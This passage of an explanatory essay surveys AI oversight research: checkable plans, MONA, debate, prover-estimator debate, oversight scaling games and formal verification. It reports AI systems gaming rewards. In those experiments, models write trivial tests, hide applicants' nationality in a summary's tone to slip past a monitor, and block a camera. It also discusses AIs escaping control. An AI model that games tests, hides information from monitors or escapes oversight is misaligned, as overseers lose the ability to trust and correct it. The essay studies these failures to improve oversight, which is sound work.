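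In an experiment with expert reviewers, NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, had separate committees judge the same papers. According to Leike, the committees agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper, and 94% of the time on accepting papers rated highly enough for a presentation. He estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and 12 hours to review, with four reviews of three hours each. He finds the agreement "incredibly high" given how little time reviewing takes compared with writing.

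The first figure is less impressive than it sounds. If each committee accepts a quarter of the papers, two committees choosing at random would agree 62.5% of the time, mostly by rejecting the same papers. With 77% agreement, they would disagree about 23% of papers, or 11.5% in each direction, so each would reject nearly half of what the other accepted. Those 12 hours of reviewing do provide real information, as Leike says, but a process whose acceptances would so often be rejected by a second committee would be a poor way to protect the diamond. Two committees can also agree and both be wrong. A fairer comparison for the rule would let reviewers reject everything they weren't sure of, which a conference can't do because it has to fill its programme.

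More time and expertise help, but they do not guarantee success. Mathematicians generally accepted Alfred Kempe's proof that four colours are enough for any map, and nobody found its error for eleven years, even though Kempe was not trying to mislead them. Training against human judgement may make checking harder. In 2024, Wen and colleagues reported that language models trained on human feedback had become better at convincing evaluators of wrong answers. The overseer should therefore be wary of assuming that she will judge plans from a planner that has learned from her approvals as well as she has judged honest human work.

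### Whether checkable plans can be powerful enough

Suppose the overseer approves only plans whose consequences she really knows. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long held that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, argues that such plans would still be too weak to prevent a catastrophe. He made the argument in "AGI Ruin", a 2022 list of reasons for pessimism. AGI is short for artificial general intelligence, an AI with abilities at least as broad as a person's. He writes that no "pivotal output of an AGI" is both "humanly checkable" and something people could use to save the world safely after checking it.

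A *pivotal act*, in Yudkowsky's terms, is one powerful enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His stock example is destroying all the specialised chips on which developers train AI, though he says that he doesn't actually recommend this. His argument that nobody could check such a plan runs roughly as follows:

1. People cannot carry out a pivotal act today, so an AI that could do it must have worked out something about the world that they don't know.
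2. At the least, it knows that a certain sequence of actions leads to the desired result.
3. People therefore cannot use their own knowledge to work out everything that the sequence would do.

He adds that an AI whose actions people could fully understand in advance would have to be much weaker than humans in the relevant field, since people couldn't be sure of understanding even a hostile human of equal intelligence that well. Elsewhere in the list he compares the problem to showing people in the thirteenth century the design of an air conditioner. They could study it correctly and still not see why cold air comes out, because it relies on laws of physics they hadn't discovered.

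The third step doesn't follow from the other two. A person may fail to think of a plan while already knowing everything she needs to assess it, just as someone who can't factor a large number can confirm the factors by multiplying them once she has them. The argument works much better for plans that depend on unfamiliar laws of nature. Even then, the thirteenth-century observers could switch on the air conditioner and feel the cold, although this would not tell them about side effects. Yudkowsky also requires people to know all of a plan's effects, while the checkable-only rule requires them to know only the important ones. His comparison with a hostile human counts mainly against requiring that every action an AI could take be understandable, and less against picking out the understandable plans from a large number that mostly aren't.

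These objections show that a pivotal and checkable plan is possible, but they don't identify one. Yudkowsky can fairly ask what it would be, and his critics mostly answer that nobody needs one. Christiano calls the claim that humans couldn't verify such outputs "probably wrong and clearly overconfident", and he also rejects the idea that safety depends on a single decisive act. He argues that well-behaved AI systems could reduce the danger gradually by advancing safety research, demonstrating convincingly that unsafe systems are a threat, and using up opportunities that an unsafe system might otherwise use to grow quickly. He expects early systems to complete impressive projects by learning smaller tasks, with quick feedback on each, and combining those abilities in large collaborations. On this view, the rule's adequacy depends on whether many modest, checkable outputs can together achieve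 what a single enormous output that humans couldn't check would have done.

Dividing up the work makes each check easier, but more checks mean more chances to accept a bad component by mistake. This would be tolerable if people could find and repair the component before it did much harm. It would be much less tolerable in a case Wentworth describes, where 100 workers each make one part of an expensive product that nobody can test as a whole beforehand. A single faulty part ruins the product, and after it fails, even the worker who made a backup connector may not know whether he did his job properly.

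Parts that are harmless separately may also be harmful together. One approved plan might let the vault's computer adjust the camera to save power, and another might let it open a service hatch for cleaning. If the camera turns away whenever the hatch is open, the hatch is left open and unwatched, which neither plan would cause alone. Somebody therefore has to check the plans in combination, and as more plans are approved, this may become as difficult as the check that dividing the work was supposed to avoid.

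## Training a system to take steps its overseer can judge in advance

Filtering finished plans does not change how the planner comes up with them. If developers keep training the planner on the results of the plans the overseer approves, a plan that fools her and yields perfect footage counts as a success. Training then makes similar plans more likely, and the planner gets steadily better at passing the filter.

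Some researchers would instead build the restriction into training. They would reward each step according to how good it looks to the overseer beforehand, and never for its later results. The system then gains nothing from a step whose benefit the overseer can't foresee, whether it is harmful or brilliant.

### From approved actions to supervised reasoning

Paul Christiano proposed a design of this kind in 2014 and called it an *approval-directed agent*. As he restates it in Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, the agent picks the action that a human operator would rate highest "upon reflection". He contrasts this with a goal-directed agent, which maximises some measure of how well things turn out.

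If U measured how safe the diamond looks on camera, a goal-directed agent would fake the footage whenever it could, whereas an approval-directed agent would not, as long as the owner would disapprove of faking on reflection. Christiano also thinks the owner would find it easier to judge actions than outcomes, because judging outcomes directly would in principle require evaluating the entire future, while judging actions only requires recognising a sensible next step. In practice, developers have only the ratings she gives with limited time and knowledge, which may differ from what she would think on reflection.

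"Supervise Process, not Outcomes" (Ought, 2022), an essay by Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of a research organisation that was building an AI research assistant, applies similar thinking to reasoning. *Process supervision* means rewarding an AI for steps the overseer judges sound instead of for the results that follow. For example, an AI that advises a business on trades and hiring could learn from the company's returns which decisions look good in hindsight. Under process supervision, it would imitate decisions that look good in advance to a human supervisor who has examined them thoroughly. Stuhlmüller and Byun expect this to help soon with tasks that offer no results to train on, such as long-range forecasting, and later to keep powerful systems from gaming measures of success.

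They also describe a compromise in which an opaque predictor of long-term returns chooses among decisions that look about equally good in advance. Like a planner that picks the approved plan with the best forecast, the predictor will favour any approved decision that inflates the measured returns.

OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* reports that models performed better at mathematics when they received feedback on each step of their reasoning (process supervision) than when they received feedback on the final answer alone. But judging every step is not enough to prevent tricks. In ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding what it does, a step also gets credit for the rewards that later steps collect. A system can therefore learn steps that look acceptable but set up a later trick.

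### How MONA cuts off later rewards

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) presents a Google DeepMind method that removes this credit. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The method targets *multi-step reward hacking*, in which a system gets a high score from an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps, none of which is sufficient alone.

Let r_i be the reward for step i, T the last step, and γ a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. At step i, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest expected value of

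r_i + γr_{i+1} + γ²r_{i+2} + … + γ^(T−i) r_T.

MONA favours the action with the highest value of

I_i + A_i,

where I_i is the immediate reward and A_i is the overseer's forecast of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The training is short-sighted, or myopic, because it ignores everything after the current step. The system can still learn to act with the future in mind, but only so far as the overseer's forecasts reward it for doing so. In practice, developers can record the system's attempts at a task as usual, cut each attempt into single steps, and train on every step as if the task ended there.

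In the plan described earlier, cold air and vibrating fans corrupt the computer that controls the vault's camera. Suppose the vault acts in two stages, and the overseer scores the first stage before she sees any footage. She gives 0.6 for locking an inner door and 0.4 for running the cooling and fans, which she thinks is harmless but not very useful. If the vault locks the door, the footage later scores 0.7 on average, because the thief sometimes gets in. If it runs the fans, the corrupted camera shows an undisturbed diamond and the footage scores 1.0.

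With no discounting, the fans earn 1.4 in total and the door earns 1.3, so ordinary reinforcement learning teaches the vault to run the fans. MONA compares only 0.6 for the door with 0.4 for the fans, so it teaches the vault to lock the door. This works even if the overseer knows nothing about the computer's memory and doesn't notice that the footage is false, as long as she sees no great benefit in running the fans. If she mistakenly thought that cold air protected the diamond and gave the fans 0.7, MONA would teach the vault to run them. The tampering would then result from her mistake, not from the reward for the false footage.

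Farquhar and colleagues make the point more generally with a causal influence diagram, the kind of graph Friedl and colleagues used in their work on ELK. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the system has an incentive to control every later situation and every later reward. Under MONA, it has an incentive to control only the current situation, the immediate reward and the overseer's approval. It can therefore still gain by misleading the overseer about the step she is judging.

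MONA would not help with the SmartVault as the 2021 report describes it, because the planner submits a whole sequence of actions at once, which MONA would treat as a single step. To use MONA, the developers would have to make the vault act in stages and judge each stage separately. MONA also affects only what a system learns, and does not block actions once the system is in use. The owner could also accept only plans she can check, with less reason to fear that training had taught the planner to get bad plans past her checks.

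### Code, loans and a blocked camera

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA against ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks, giving both methods the same feedback in the main comparisons.

In the first task, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, had to write ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to solve it. Another copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for coverage. The program's score was the share of those tests that it passed, less a penalty for length. The researchers told the model that it was a bad programmer, because otherwise it solved such problems so well that training could improve it little.

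After about 500 rounds of ordinary reinforcement learning, the model typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. When the problem was to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, ordinary training achieved higher measured reward, but MONA did better on separate, high-quality tests that the researchers had kept back.

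The overseer's scores ignored coverage, so they gave the MONA model no incentive to write varied tests. It presumably wrote reasonable ones because it had done so before training, and nothing in training pushed it to stop. Since MONA only left existing good behavior in place here, it might help less with a system that starts out behaving badly.

The second task involved loan applications. The model summarised an application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then accepted or rejected the loan from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality, even an indirect one. The researchers made up the data so that the "correct" decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones, and this agreed with the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time. Each correct decision scored 1 and each wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at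 most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

MONA reached roughly that limit. Ordinary reinforcement learning exceeded it, though the monitor penalised almost nothing. The ordinary model had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. It described a Welsh teacher's finances as a "very low debt-to-income ratio", but when the researchers changed only her nationality to English, it described the same figures as leaving "very little disposable income". When they swapped the nationalities on many applications, the ordinary model's score fell sharply, but the MONA model's did not.

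The reward for correct decisions was apparently enough to make the ordinary model develop a hidden code, without any pressure from the monitor. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's score, so that it rewarded references to nationality, and the model still conveyed nationality only through tone. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before training.

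The third task, Camera Dropbox, most resembles the vault. An agent on a small grid, usually four squares by four, should push one of two boxes into a hole. The task ends when a camera detects a box going in. Each box in the hole earns 1 point, and each move costs 0.01. The agent can earn more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole. The researchers calculated the overseer's forecasts from a policy that already behaved as they wanted, and varied how many moves ahead the training looked. The agent did the task properly with accurate forecasts and a horizon of one move, but learned to block the camera with longer horizons.

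Adding random errors to the forecasts made the short-sighted agent less reliable, but even with large errors, the researchers could find a somewhat longer horizon at which it usually did the task without tampering. They also started one agent from a policy that always blocked the camera, and training with MONA stopped this behavior. This is some reassurance about systems that start out behaving badly, though the forecasts in this case came from a policy that already did the task correctly.

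The researchers designed these tasks to make ordinary training produce a trick, so the results don't show how often it would do so elsewhere. In an auction task that they left out of their main results, ordinary training produced no lasting trick. Two bidders could have raised their rewards by taking turns to win at very low prices. The bidders tried this, sometimes passing hints in their bids, but settled into ordinary competitive bidding under both methods. Farquhar and colleagues suspect problems with the training set-up.

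### Why approval cannot come from results

One way to help the overseer is to let her see what happens after a step. Farquhar and colleagues tried a version of this in the loan task. They gave each summary to a fixed copy of the model, which made the loan decision, and used that decision's score as the approval for the summary. The trained model soon learned to write summaries whose tone led the fixed copy to the "correct" answer. Nationality again affected the decisions, even though training still optimized only one step at a time.

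This is a problem for trials such as the owner's test with a glass stone. If a trial's result also determines the reward for the step that proposed it, the system can learn to make trials look good in ways nobody understands. The owner could avoid this by using the results only to decide what to carry out, not to train the system, but she would lose a lot of useful feedback.

The less the overseer's approval depends on results, the narrower the range of steps she will reward. In the strictest version that Farquhar and colleagues describe, she approves a step only if it would help her complete the task herself. They think she can usually be less strict and ask whether the step would be useful given that the AI will carry on from there. She could also consult better forecasters, for instance by opening a prediction market, where people bet on how well the step will work out. But a trader in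 the loan task might notice the code in a summary, realise that it would lead to a high score, and bet that the step will work out well. The overseer would then reward the trick without knowing about it.

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, which has not been peer reviewed, Heath (2026) began to test what happens when the forecasts come from a trained model instead of a calculation. He first confirmed the original contrast using data the DeepMind team had released, so this was not an independent run of the comparison. He then trained one model to predict whether a move belonged to the intended behaviour and another to predict whether it belonged to the trick, adjusted the predicted probabilities, and used the difference between them as the overseer's approval.

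| Method | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the task as intended | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% | about 1,000,000 |
| MONA, calculated approval | 0.0% | 99.9% | about 1,000,000 |
| MONA, learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% | 1,536 |

With the learned overseer, the agent did not tamper, but it mostly failed to do anything useful. Heath attributes this to too little training, which is plausible because his agent had about 1/650 as much as the others. The absence of tampering is therefore weak evidence that the overseer works, since an agent that rarely gets one box into the hole is unlikely to manage the longer sequence of steps that tampering requires. His overseer also learned from examples of tampering, and MONA is meant for cases where nobody can supply them.

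### The good strategies that training leaves out

MONA discourages harmful steps that the overseer can't understand by discouraging all steps whose value she can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts at first thought the move was a mistake, but it turned out to be brilliant. A system trained on the experts' approval would probably not have learned it. Missing such moves has no benefit in Go, because the rules define winning exactly. But where the measure of success is unreliable, a surprising move with a high score may be brilliant or may exploit a flaw in the measure.

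For this reason, in January 2025 the DeepMind researchers advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, whose tricks developers could still mostly find and correct. They made an exception for cases where even rare hidden failures would be intolerable and nobody trusts the monitor to catch them all. They warn that training against a weak monitor is like treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, since it tends to leave the misbehaviour that the monitor can't detect.

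Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects a much greater loss. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, he examines a version of process supervision described by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In this version, the AI thinks for a while without access to the outside world and then proposes a step. Auditors examine some of the proposals before anyone carries them out, and training adjusts only the thinking that led to the proposal being audited.

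Byrnes points out that such an AI would be much stranger than an employee with no interest in the company, because even a lazy employee remembers that he has to face his boss next week. The AI's training would give it no stake in anything after the current audit, including whether the project succeeds. Only the auditor's judgement would guide the project, and Byrnes doubts that the auditor could guide it well.

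Suppose the AI is designing an aeroplane and proposes to ask a bolt supplier what temperature its factory uses to temper steel. This may be the right question, but an auditor can't tell unless she knows metallurgy and has followed the design closely. To steer the project, she would have to pick the useful question out of perhaps a million that look equally sensible. Byrnes thinks the project would go worse than if she had done it all herself, unless auditing it took her about as much work as redoing it.

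A theorem in *MONA* seems to contradict this. Suppose the approval for a step is the total reward that a human expert could expect to earn if she took over immediately afterwards. The trained system then maximises

I(s, a) + E[v(s′)],

where s is the current situation, a is the action, s′ is the situation that follows, and v(s′) is the reward the expert would earn from there on. The expert's own next action is one of the options, so the system always picks something at least as good by this measure. It follows that its expected total reward is never lower than hers, and that it does as well as possible if she does. The theorem assumes that the forecasts v are right, though, and Byrnes's objection is that an auditor who has not followed the project could not make such forecasts.

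It therefore matters how much wrong forecasts hurt a system's performance. The grid-world results suggest that random errors are tolerable, at least with a slightly longer horizon. In the comments on the DeepMind team's summary of the work, one person asked whether an AI that uses a computer would end up taking actions that please its judges but accomplish nothing. One reply gave the example of booking a restaurant table. An inattentive overseer might approve a click on "Menu", but she would then see the menu and approve going back, so the AI would be somewhat inefficient but still get the table.

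That seems right for tasks where a person would soon notice mistakes. It is less convincing for the bolts, where the auditor may never find out which question mattered. But Byrnes's comparison with a million equally sensible proposals is probably too pessimistic for an AI that has learned from human writing how competent engineers proceed. Such an AI would mostly propose reasonable questions, and the auditor's approval would only have to improve on them. Byrnes says his argument assumes an AI that learns mostly by reinforcement, as he thinks people do, and may not apply to language models.

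He has another example that is harder to answer. An AI says it is uncertain about a laser safety rule and proposes to buy the official standard for $225. The purchase is worthwhile only if the AI doesn't know the rule, but the auditor can't check that, and training rewards the AI for whatever proposal sounds best. This is a small case of eliciting latent knowledge, the problem that the checkable-only rule was supposed to avoid. The owner might pay the $225, but a long project could involve thousands of such requests, and for the more expensive ones she would want to know whether the AI already had the information.

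### Tricks in a single step and goals from elsewhere

MONA does not protect against tricks that fit within one step. In the programming task, a model sometimes passed its tests by listing the expected answers instead of solving the problem, though the penalty for long programs discouraged this. An AI can also tell people what they want to hear in a single reply. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah argue in a blog post about their paper that such tricks are easier to catch than longer ones and usually do less harm, since a single action offers fewer ways to undermine the overseer's judgement.

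Whether this holds depends on the size of the steps. Under the proposal, each step should be small enough for the overseer to judge accurately and too small to do unacceptable damage on its own. For a very capable system, this might require very short steps. But it is often harder to tell whether a shorter step is useful, because it contributes so little and the overseer needs to understand more of what came before. For example, the vault's owner could easily confirm that opening one valve is harmless but would struggle to say whether it helps.

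Developers could also train the system to look a few steps ahead, to recover some of the lost performance. The DeepMind paper recommends adjusting this horizon to balance safety against ability, but shows that the results do not always change gradually. In a small constructed example, a system that looks one step ahead scores 91 points, the best possible, while one that looks two steps ahead scores −91. A short-sighted system may also begin a multi-step trick by accident if the first step happens to look good.

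A more basic limitation is that MONA controls only the incentives from one kind of training. A system may already have goals from imitating human writing or from earlier training, and may pursue them over many steps even though MONA does not reward this. Farquhar and colleagues mention that such a system might choose a single step that commits its future selves to its own goal.

Byrnes thinks that process supervision could even help to create such goals. If an AI spends an hour on private reasoning before each proposal, training rewards whatever reasoning leads to a good audit. That is likely to include planning, finding unusual solutions and working out how the auditor thinks. It may also include preferences about the future, because an AI that favours what the auditor expects to turn out well will usually score well. In ordinary circumstances, those preferences would lead the AI to propose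 steps the auditor approves of. They might lead it to act against her wishes only when it had a chance to escape her control, and a low score would then come too late to stop it.

He does accept that Karnofsky's method solves a narrower problem. It would stop training from rewarding small, unnoticed grabs for money or influence, and so from encouraging larger ones. Karnofsky replies that an AI could still acquire dangerous goals under process supervision, but that this seems noticeably less likely than when training directly rewards unintended outcomes. The experiments with MONA don't address this disagreement, because they measured only whether systems learned tricks that the training would have rewarded.

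## Making more plans checkable with AI assistants and formal proofs

If the vault's owner studies how vibration affects her computer, she can catch the fan plan. She may also be able to approve plans she used to reject because she couldn't tell what they would do to the computer's memory. Which plans are checkable therefore depends on the overseer's knowledge and tools.

*Scalable oversight* refers to methods that use AI assistance to let people judge work they could not judge alone. People can also study what an AI has learned until they can apply that knowledge themselves, or ask for a proof that a simple program can check. Each method has to lead the overseer to something she can confirm herself.

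### Splitting up a plan and arguing about the parts

The simplest form of assistance is decomposition. The claim that the diamond will be on its pedestal at dawn splits into claims about the door, the roof, the power supply and so on, and each of these splits further until a person can check each piece in a few minutes. Four rounds of splitting each claim into ten would produce 10,000 small claims, and paying people to check them all might cost more than the diamond is worth.

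Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate* in 2018 as a way to avoid checking everything. One AI defends a claim and another attacks it. The attacker chooses which of the ten parts to dispute, then which part of that part, and so on. After four choices, the person has a single small claim to judge. If the original claim is false and the defender has broken it down validly, at least one part is false at every level, so an attacker that always picks a false part will reach a small claim the person can see is false. Irving and colleagues proved that, with ideal debaters, a person can use debate to judge questions that are far too complex for her to work out herself.

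Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example from software. One AI has written a large change to a program, and a second AI reviews it:

1. The reviewer claims that a particular function returns the wrong value for a particular input.
2. The coder traces the function on that input and argues that the value is right.
3. The reviewer picks one step of the trace, which calls a library (code that somebody else wrote), and claims that the library behaves differently.
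4. The coder cites the library's documentation.
5. The reviewer replies that the company's servers run a different version from the one in the documentation.

The judge can now look up which version the servers run, without reading the rest of the code. If the coder is right, she learns only that this objection fails. She can still accept the whole change because a capable reviewer, trained to win, would have raised a better objection if it had one. She isn't taking either AI's word, but she is relying on the reviewer's skill and on the two AIs not cooperating against her.

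Debate could help with the fan plan. A critic might claim that cold and vibration together corrupt the computer's memory, and the owner could test this on a spare computer. But the critic would have to know this fact and bring it up, and Christiano doubts that debate can draw out everything an AI knows.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

An *obfuscated argument* is a long argument with a flaw that neither side can locate, even when the attacker knows the argument is wrong.

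Suppose x is the product of two secret primes, each hundreds of digits long, and the defender claims that x is prime, knowing that this is false. It splits the numbers between 1 and x into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. The attacker knows that at least one of these claims is false, because it has run the Miller–Rabin test, which quickly shows that a number is not prime without finding its factors. But to tell which claim is false, it would have to factor x, and nobody knows a fast way to do that. The attacker therefore guesses a range, the defender splits that range into ten, and they repeat this until a single number is left. The judge divides x by that number, finds that it doesn't go in exactly, and declares the defender the winner.

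A judge could run the Miller–Rabin test herself, but few questions have such a test. Experiments that Barnes reported in 2020 found that obfuscated arguments also arise without anyone designing them. In the vault, the planner might present 10,000 steps and claim that each is harmless. A critic that had seen many similar plans might be confident that this one would lose the diamond, but be unable to identify the step responsible.

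If a plan is accepted unless the critic finds the fault, obfuscated arguments will cause bad plans to be accepted. But if the critic can block a plan just by expressing doubt, the owner may lose many good plans. In earlier work, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras avoided the problem by making the defender write out the entire argument in a form a person could judge. For the software example, this means documentation complete enough to answer any plausible criticism. Writing it would take most of the labour that debate was supposed to save.

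### Asking the critic for probabilities

Prover-estimator debate no longer requires the critic to find the flaw. The *prover* breaks its claim into parts, and the *estimator* estimates how likely each part is to be true. The prover then chooses a part to pursue and says whether that estimate is too high or too low. It earns a reward only if it is right, and the reward grows with the size of the estimator's error. Once the claim has been broken down far enough, a person judges one small claim.

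Suppose the prover splits a claim into ten parts, one of which is false, and neither AI knows which. In ordinary debate, the attacker has a one in ten chance of disputing the false part, and if the prover hides the flaw again in the next round, the chance falls to one in a hundred. In the new version, the estimator can say that each part is 90% likely to be true but that exactly one is false, so the whole claim fails. Whichever part the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate for it is off by only a tenth. After another round of hiding, the error is about a hundredth. The prover gains little from errors this small. If neither AI can locate the flaw, the prover loses. This puts the burden on the side that wants approval, as the checkable-only rule does.

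The main theorem uses a number ρ for how sensitive a conclusion is to errors in its parts. If each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. Let d be the number of levels in the breakdown. Then:

- a prover that can answer every part correctly, using a breakdown with sensitivity ρ, can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever the estimator does;
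- against any prover, there is an estimator with comparable computing power that holds the prover's average payoff to at most p/ρ^(d+1) + η, where p is the share of questions that the prover answers correctly and η is a small error.

A prover that was right about half the questions would therefore earn at most about half of what an honest, fully capable one could. Developers could tell from the average payoff whether training had worked.

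Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate sensitivity with medical research. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that most studies do. To overturn the claim, a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong, so ρ is 4. A 50-step plan that fails if any step fails is much more sensitive. Its ρ is 50, so a 1% chance of error in each step could add up to a 50% chance that the plan fails. An honest prover may lose when it defends such a plan, and the owner then misses a good option. The limit on a dishonest prover's winnings still holds, so the method errs on the side of rejecting plans.

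Calling the computing power "comparable" is generous. With ρ at 4 and five levels, the honest prover's guaranteed payoff is only 1/4,096. The error η has to be well below that, and the proof's bound on the estimator's computation grows with 1/η², a factor of more than 16 million. The bound also grows exponentially with the number of parts at each level, so the prover can offer only a few at a time. The method should save work over writing out the full argument only when ρ is much smaller than the number of parts at each level. If every part has to hold, as in many plans for guarding a diamond, ρ equals the number of parts and the expected saving disappears.

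The guarantee also holds only on average over some range of questions, so a dishonest prover could still win on rare ones, and a wide search may find them. The theorem also assumes that the person answers the smallest questions correctly. If a debate about the fans came down to whether vibration affects memory, and the owner confidently said no, the protocol could not correct her.

### Overseeing a much stronger system

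A stronger AI may outplay a weaker one that checks it. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured this with four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from evading oversight. In Mafia, villagers try to work out which player is secretly killing them. In Debate, two models argue and a judge tries to pick the true side. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a fault in a working program and another looks for it. In Wargames, an AI at a fictional company tries to escape over five simulated months while a monitor tries to stop it and a third model narrates the events.

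The researchers rated the players with the Elo system from chess, in which a player with a 400-point lead should win 10 games out of 11. They fitted lines relating each model's general ability to its skill in each role, then used those lines to calculate how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points stronger in general ability than the original, trusted Guard.

| Game | Calculated success rate |
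|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Debate has by far the highest success rate, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time. These figures already account for *nested oversight*, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks one stronger still. Every check has to succeed, and the researchers chose the number of checks that gave the best overall result. The rates fall further when the gap in ability is wider.

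The results from the separate games are somewhat encouraging. In Debate, stronger models were better judges but no better at winning as debaters. In Backdoor Code, stronger attackers succeeded more often because more of their hidden faults worked, but their working faults were no harder to detect than those from weaker models.

These rates can't be used to predict how well oversight would work in the vault, because the researchers told the models to misbehave, the hidden faults were often obvious to humans, and describing an escape in a story is much easier than escaping. Mafia and Debate also force the Guard to make a choice, whereas an overseer can reject any plan she can't judge. But the results give no reason to expect a chain of AI checkers to catch 99.999% of tampering plans, as the owner needed for a search of a million plans. Engels and colleagues compare their results with American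 aviation, where the permitted rate is less than one fatality per 100,000 hours of flight. If a failure of oversight is permanent, even a 1% chance of failure per use makes a failure more likely than not by the 69th use.

### Teaching the overseer

The owner relies less on assistants if she understands more herself. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to teach expert chess players ideas from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing itself and plays better than any human.

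The researchers first searched AlphaZero's internal activity for patterns that accompanied particular plans. They kept the patterns that carried information missing from human games and that another AI could learn from examples. For each pattern, or concept, they found chess positions in which AlphaZero's move applied it. Four leading grandmasters, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, tried to find the best move in some of these positions. The grandmasters then studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for the same positions, and tried new positions based on the same concepts.

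| Grandmaster | Matched AlphaZero's move before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved, but each test had only 12 to 16 positions, so the gains were roughly five, three, two and one positions. The study had no comparison group that practised without AlphaZero's solutions, and the second set of positions may have been easier for some players.

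The grandmasters' comments are better evidence that they learned something. In one position, AlphaZero attacked with a bishop just to provoke a pawn move, and then retreated. The pawn move weakened the black king enough that White could later sacrifice the queen. The grandmaster had moved the bishop straight to its final square, and called AlphaZero's version "clever". This player found none of the four solutions for that concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards. A grandmaster didn't learn another concept, finding AlphaZero's move in one position before the lesson but rejecting its move in a similar position afterwards.

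Teaching could recover some of the good strategies that training on approval leaves out. A Go expert who had learned the idea behind AlphaGo's move 37 could have approved the move in advance. But the concepts in the experiment were unusually teachable, because the researchers had discarded any that another AI couldn't learn. The students were also among the best players in the world.

"Correct" in this study also meant agreeing with AlphaZero. That is reasonable in chess, where AlphaZero's results show that its judgement is good. But an overseer has to tell good plans from bad ones, and lessons from a deceptive AI could also make her agree with it more often. She would need to test what she learned, for instance by shaking a spare computer in a cold room before believing a lesson about memory.

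### Proving that a plan is safe

People make mistakes even when they check mathematics carefully. An early version of the main theorem on prover-estimator debate had an error in its definition of stability, the condition that limits ρ. Three of the six authors found and fixed the error. A proof checker avoids such mistakes by testing every step mechanically, however long the proof is.

Sorting a list of numbers shows how well this can work. The specification requires the output to be in increasing order and to contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. Without the second requirement, a program that always returned an empty list would pass. Suppose the program takes the numbers one at a time and inserts each where it belongs among those already sorted. It starts with an empty list, which is sorted, and each insertion keeps the list sorted and adds exactly one number.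 The result therefore meets both requirements for a list of any length. A user who trusts the checker only has to read the specification and assume that the computer runs the program according to the programming language's rules.

"The diamond is safe" is much harder to state in a form that can be proved. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose a framework with three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how an AI's actions affect the world. A *specification* describes which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* proves that the AI's output meets the specification if the world model is right, or at least puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. Nobody needs to understand the inner workings of the AI that devised the plan.

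The owner might require a probability of at least 99.999% that this particular diamond stays within ten centimetres of the middle of the pedestal until 6 a.m. The world model then has to cover the walls, the locks, the power supply, the computer and the thief. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people as a set of possible behaviours and requiring the plan to be safe for each of them. If the set includes everything physically possible, the proof fails because a thief with enough explosives can get in. If the set leaves out explosives, somebody has to judge whether this thief has any.

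The fan plan could pass such a test. If the model left out the effect of vibration on memory, the verifier might correctly prove that the plan is safe in that model, and the diamond could still disappear.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an AI safety researcher, makes this objection in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He thinks the framework moves the problem instead of solving it, since somebody still has to show that the world model matches the real world. He would rather people worked directly on what might go wrong. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), adds that physics, chemistry and biology are far from having a complete set of symbolic rules, and that even if they had one, accurate data about the world would be very hard to get. He expects no strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term.

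Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every argument for safety rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage because when the owner learns about vibration, she can add it to the model, and every later proof has to take it into account. She also only has to audit one model instead of thousands of plans.

Dalrymple and colleagues' other reply is less convincing. They argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But such a model might exist only inside the AI, in a form that people can't read. Extracting it in a form that people could trust would be much like eliciting latent knowledge. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves note a similar difficulty with the rule that an AI must never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, because a verifier would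 need a reliable way to extract the AI's beliefs.

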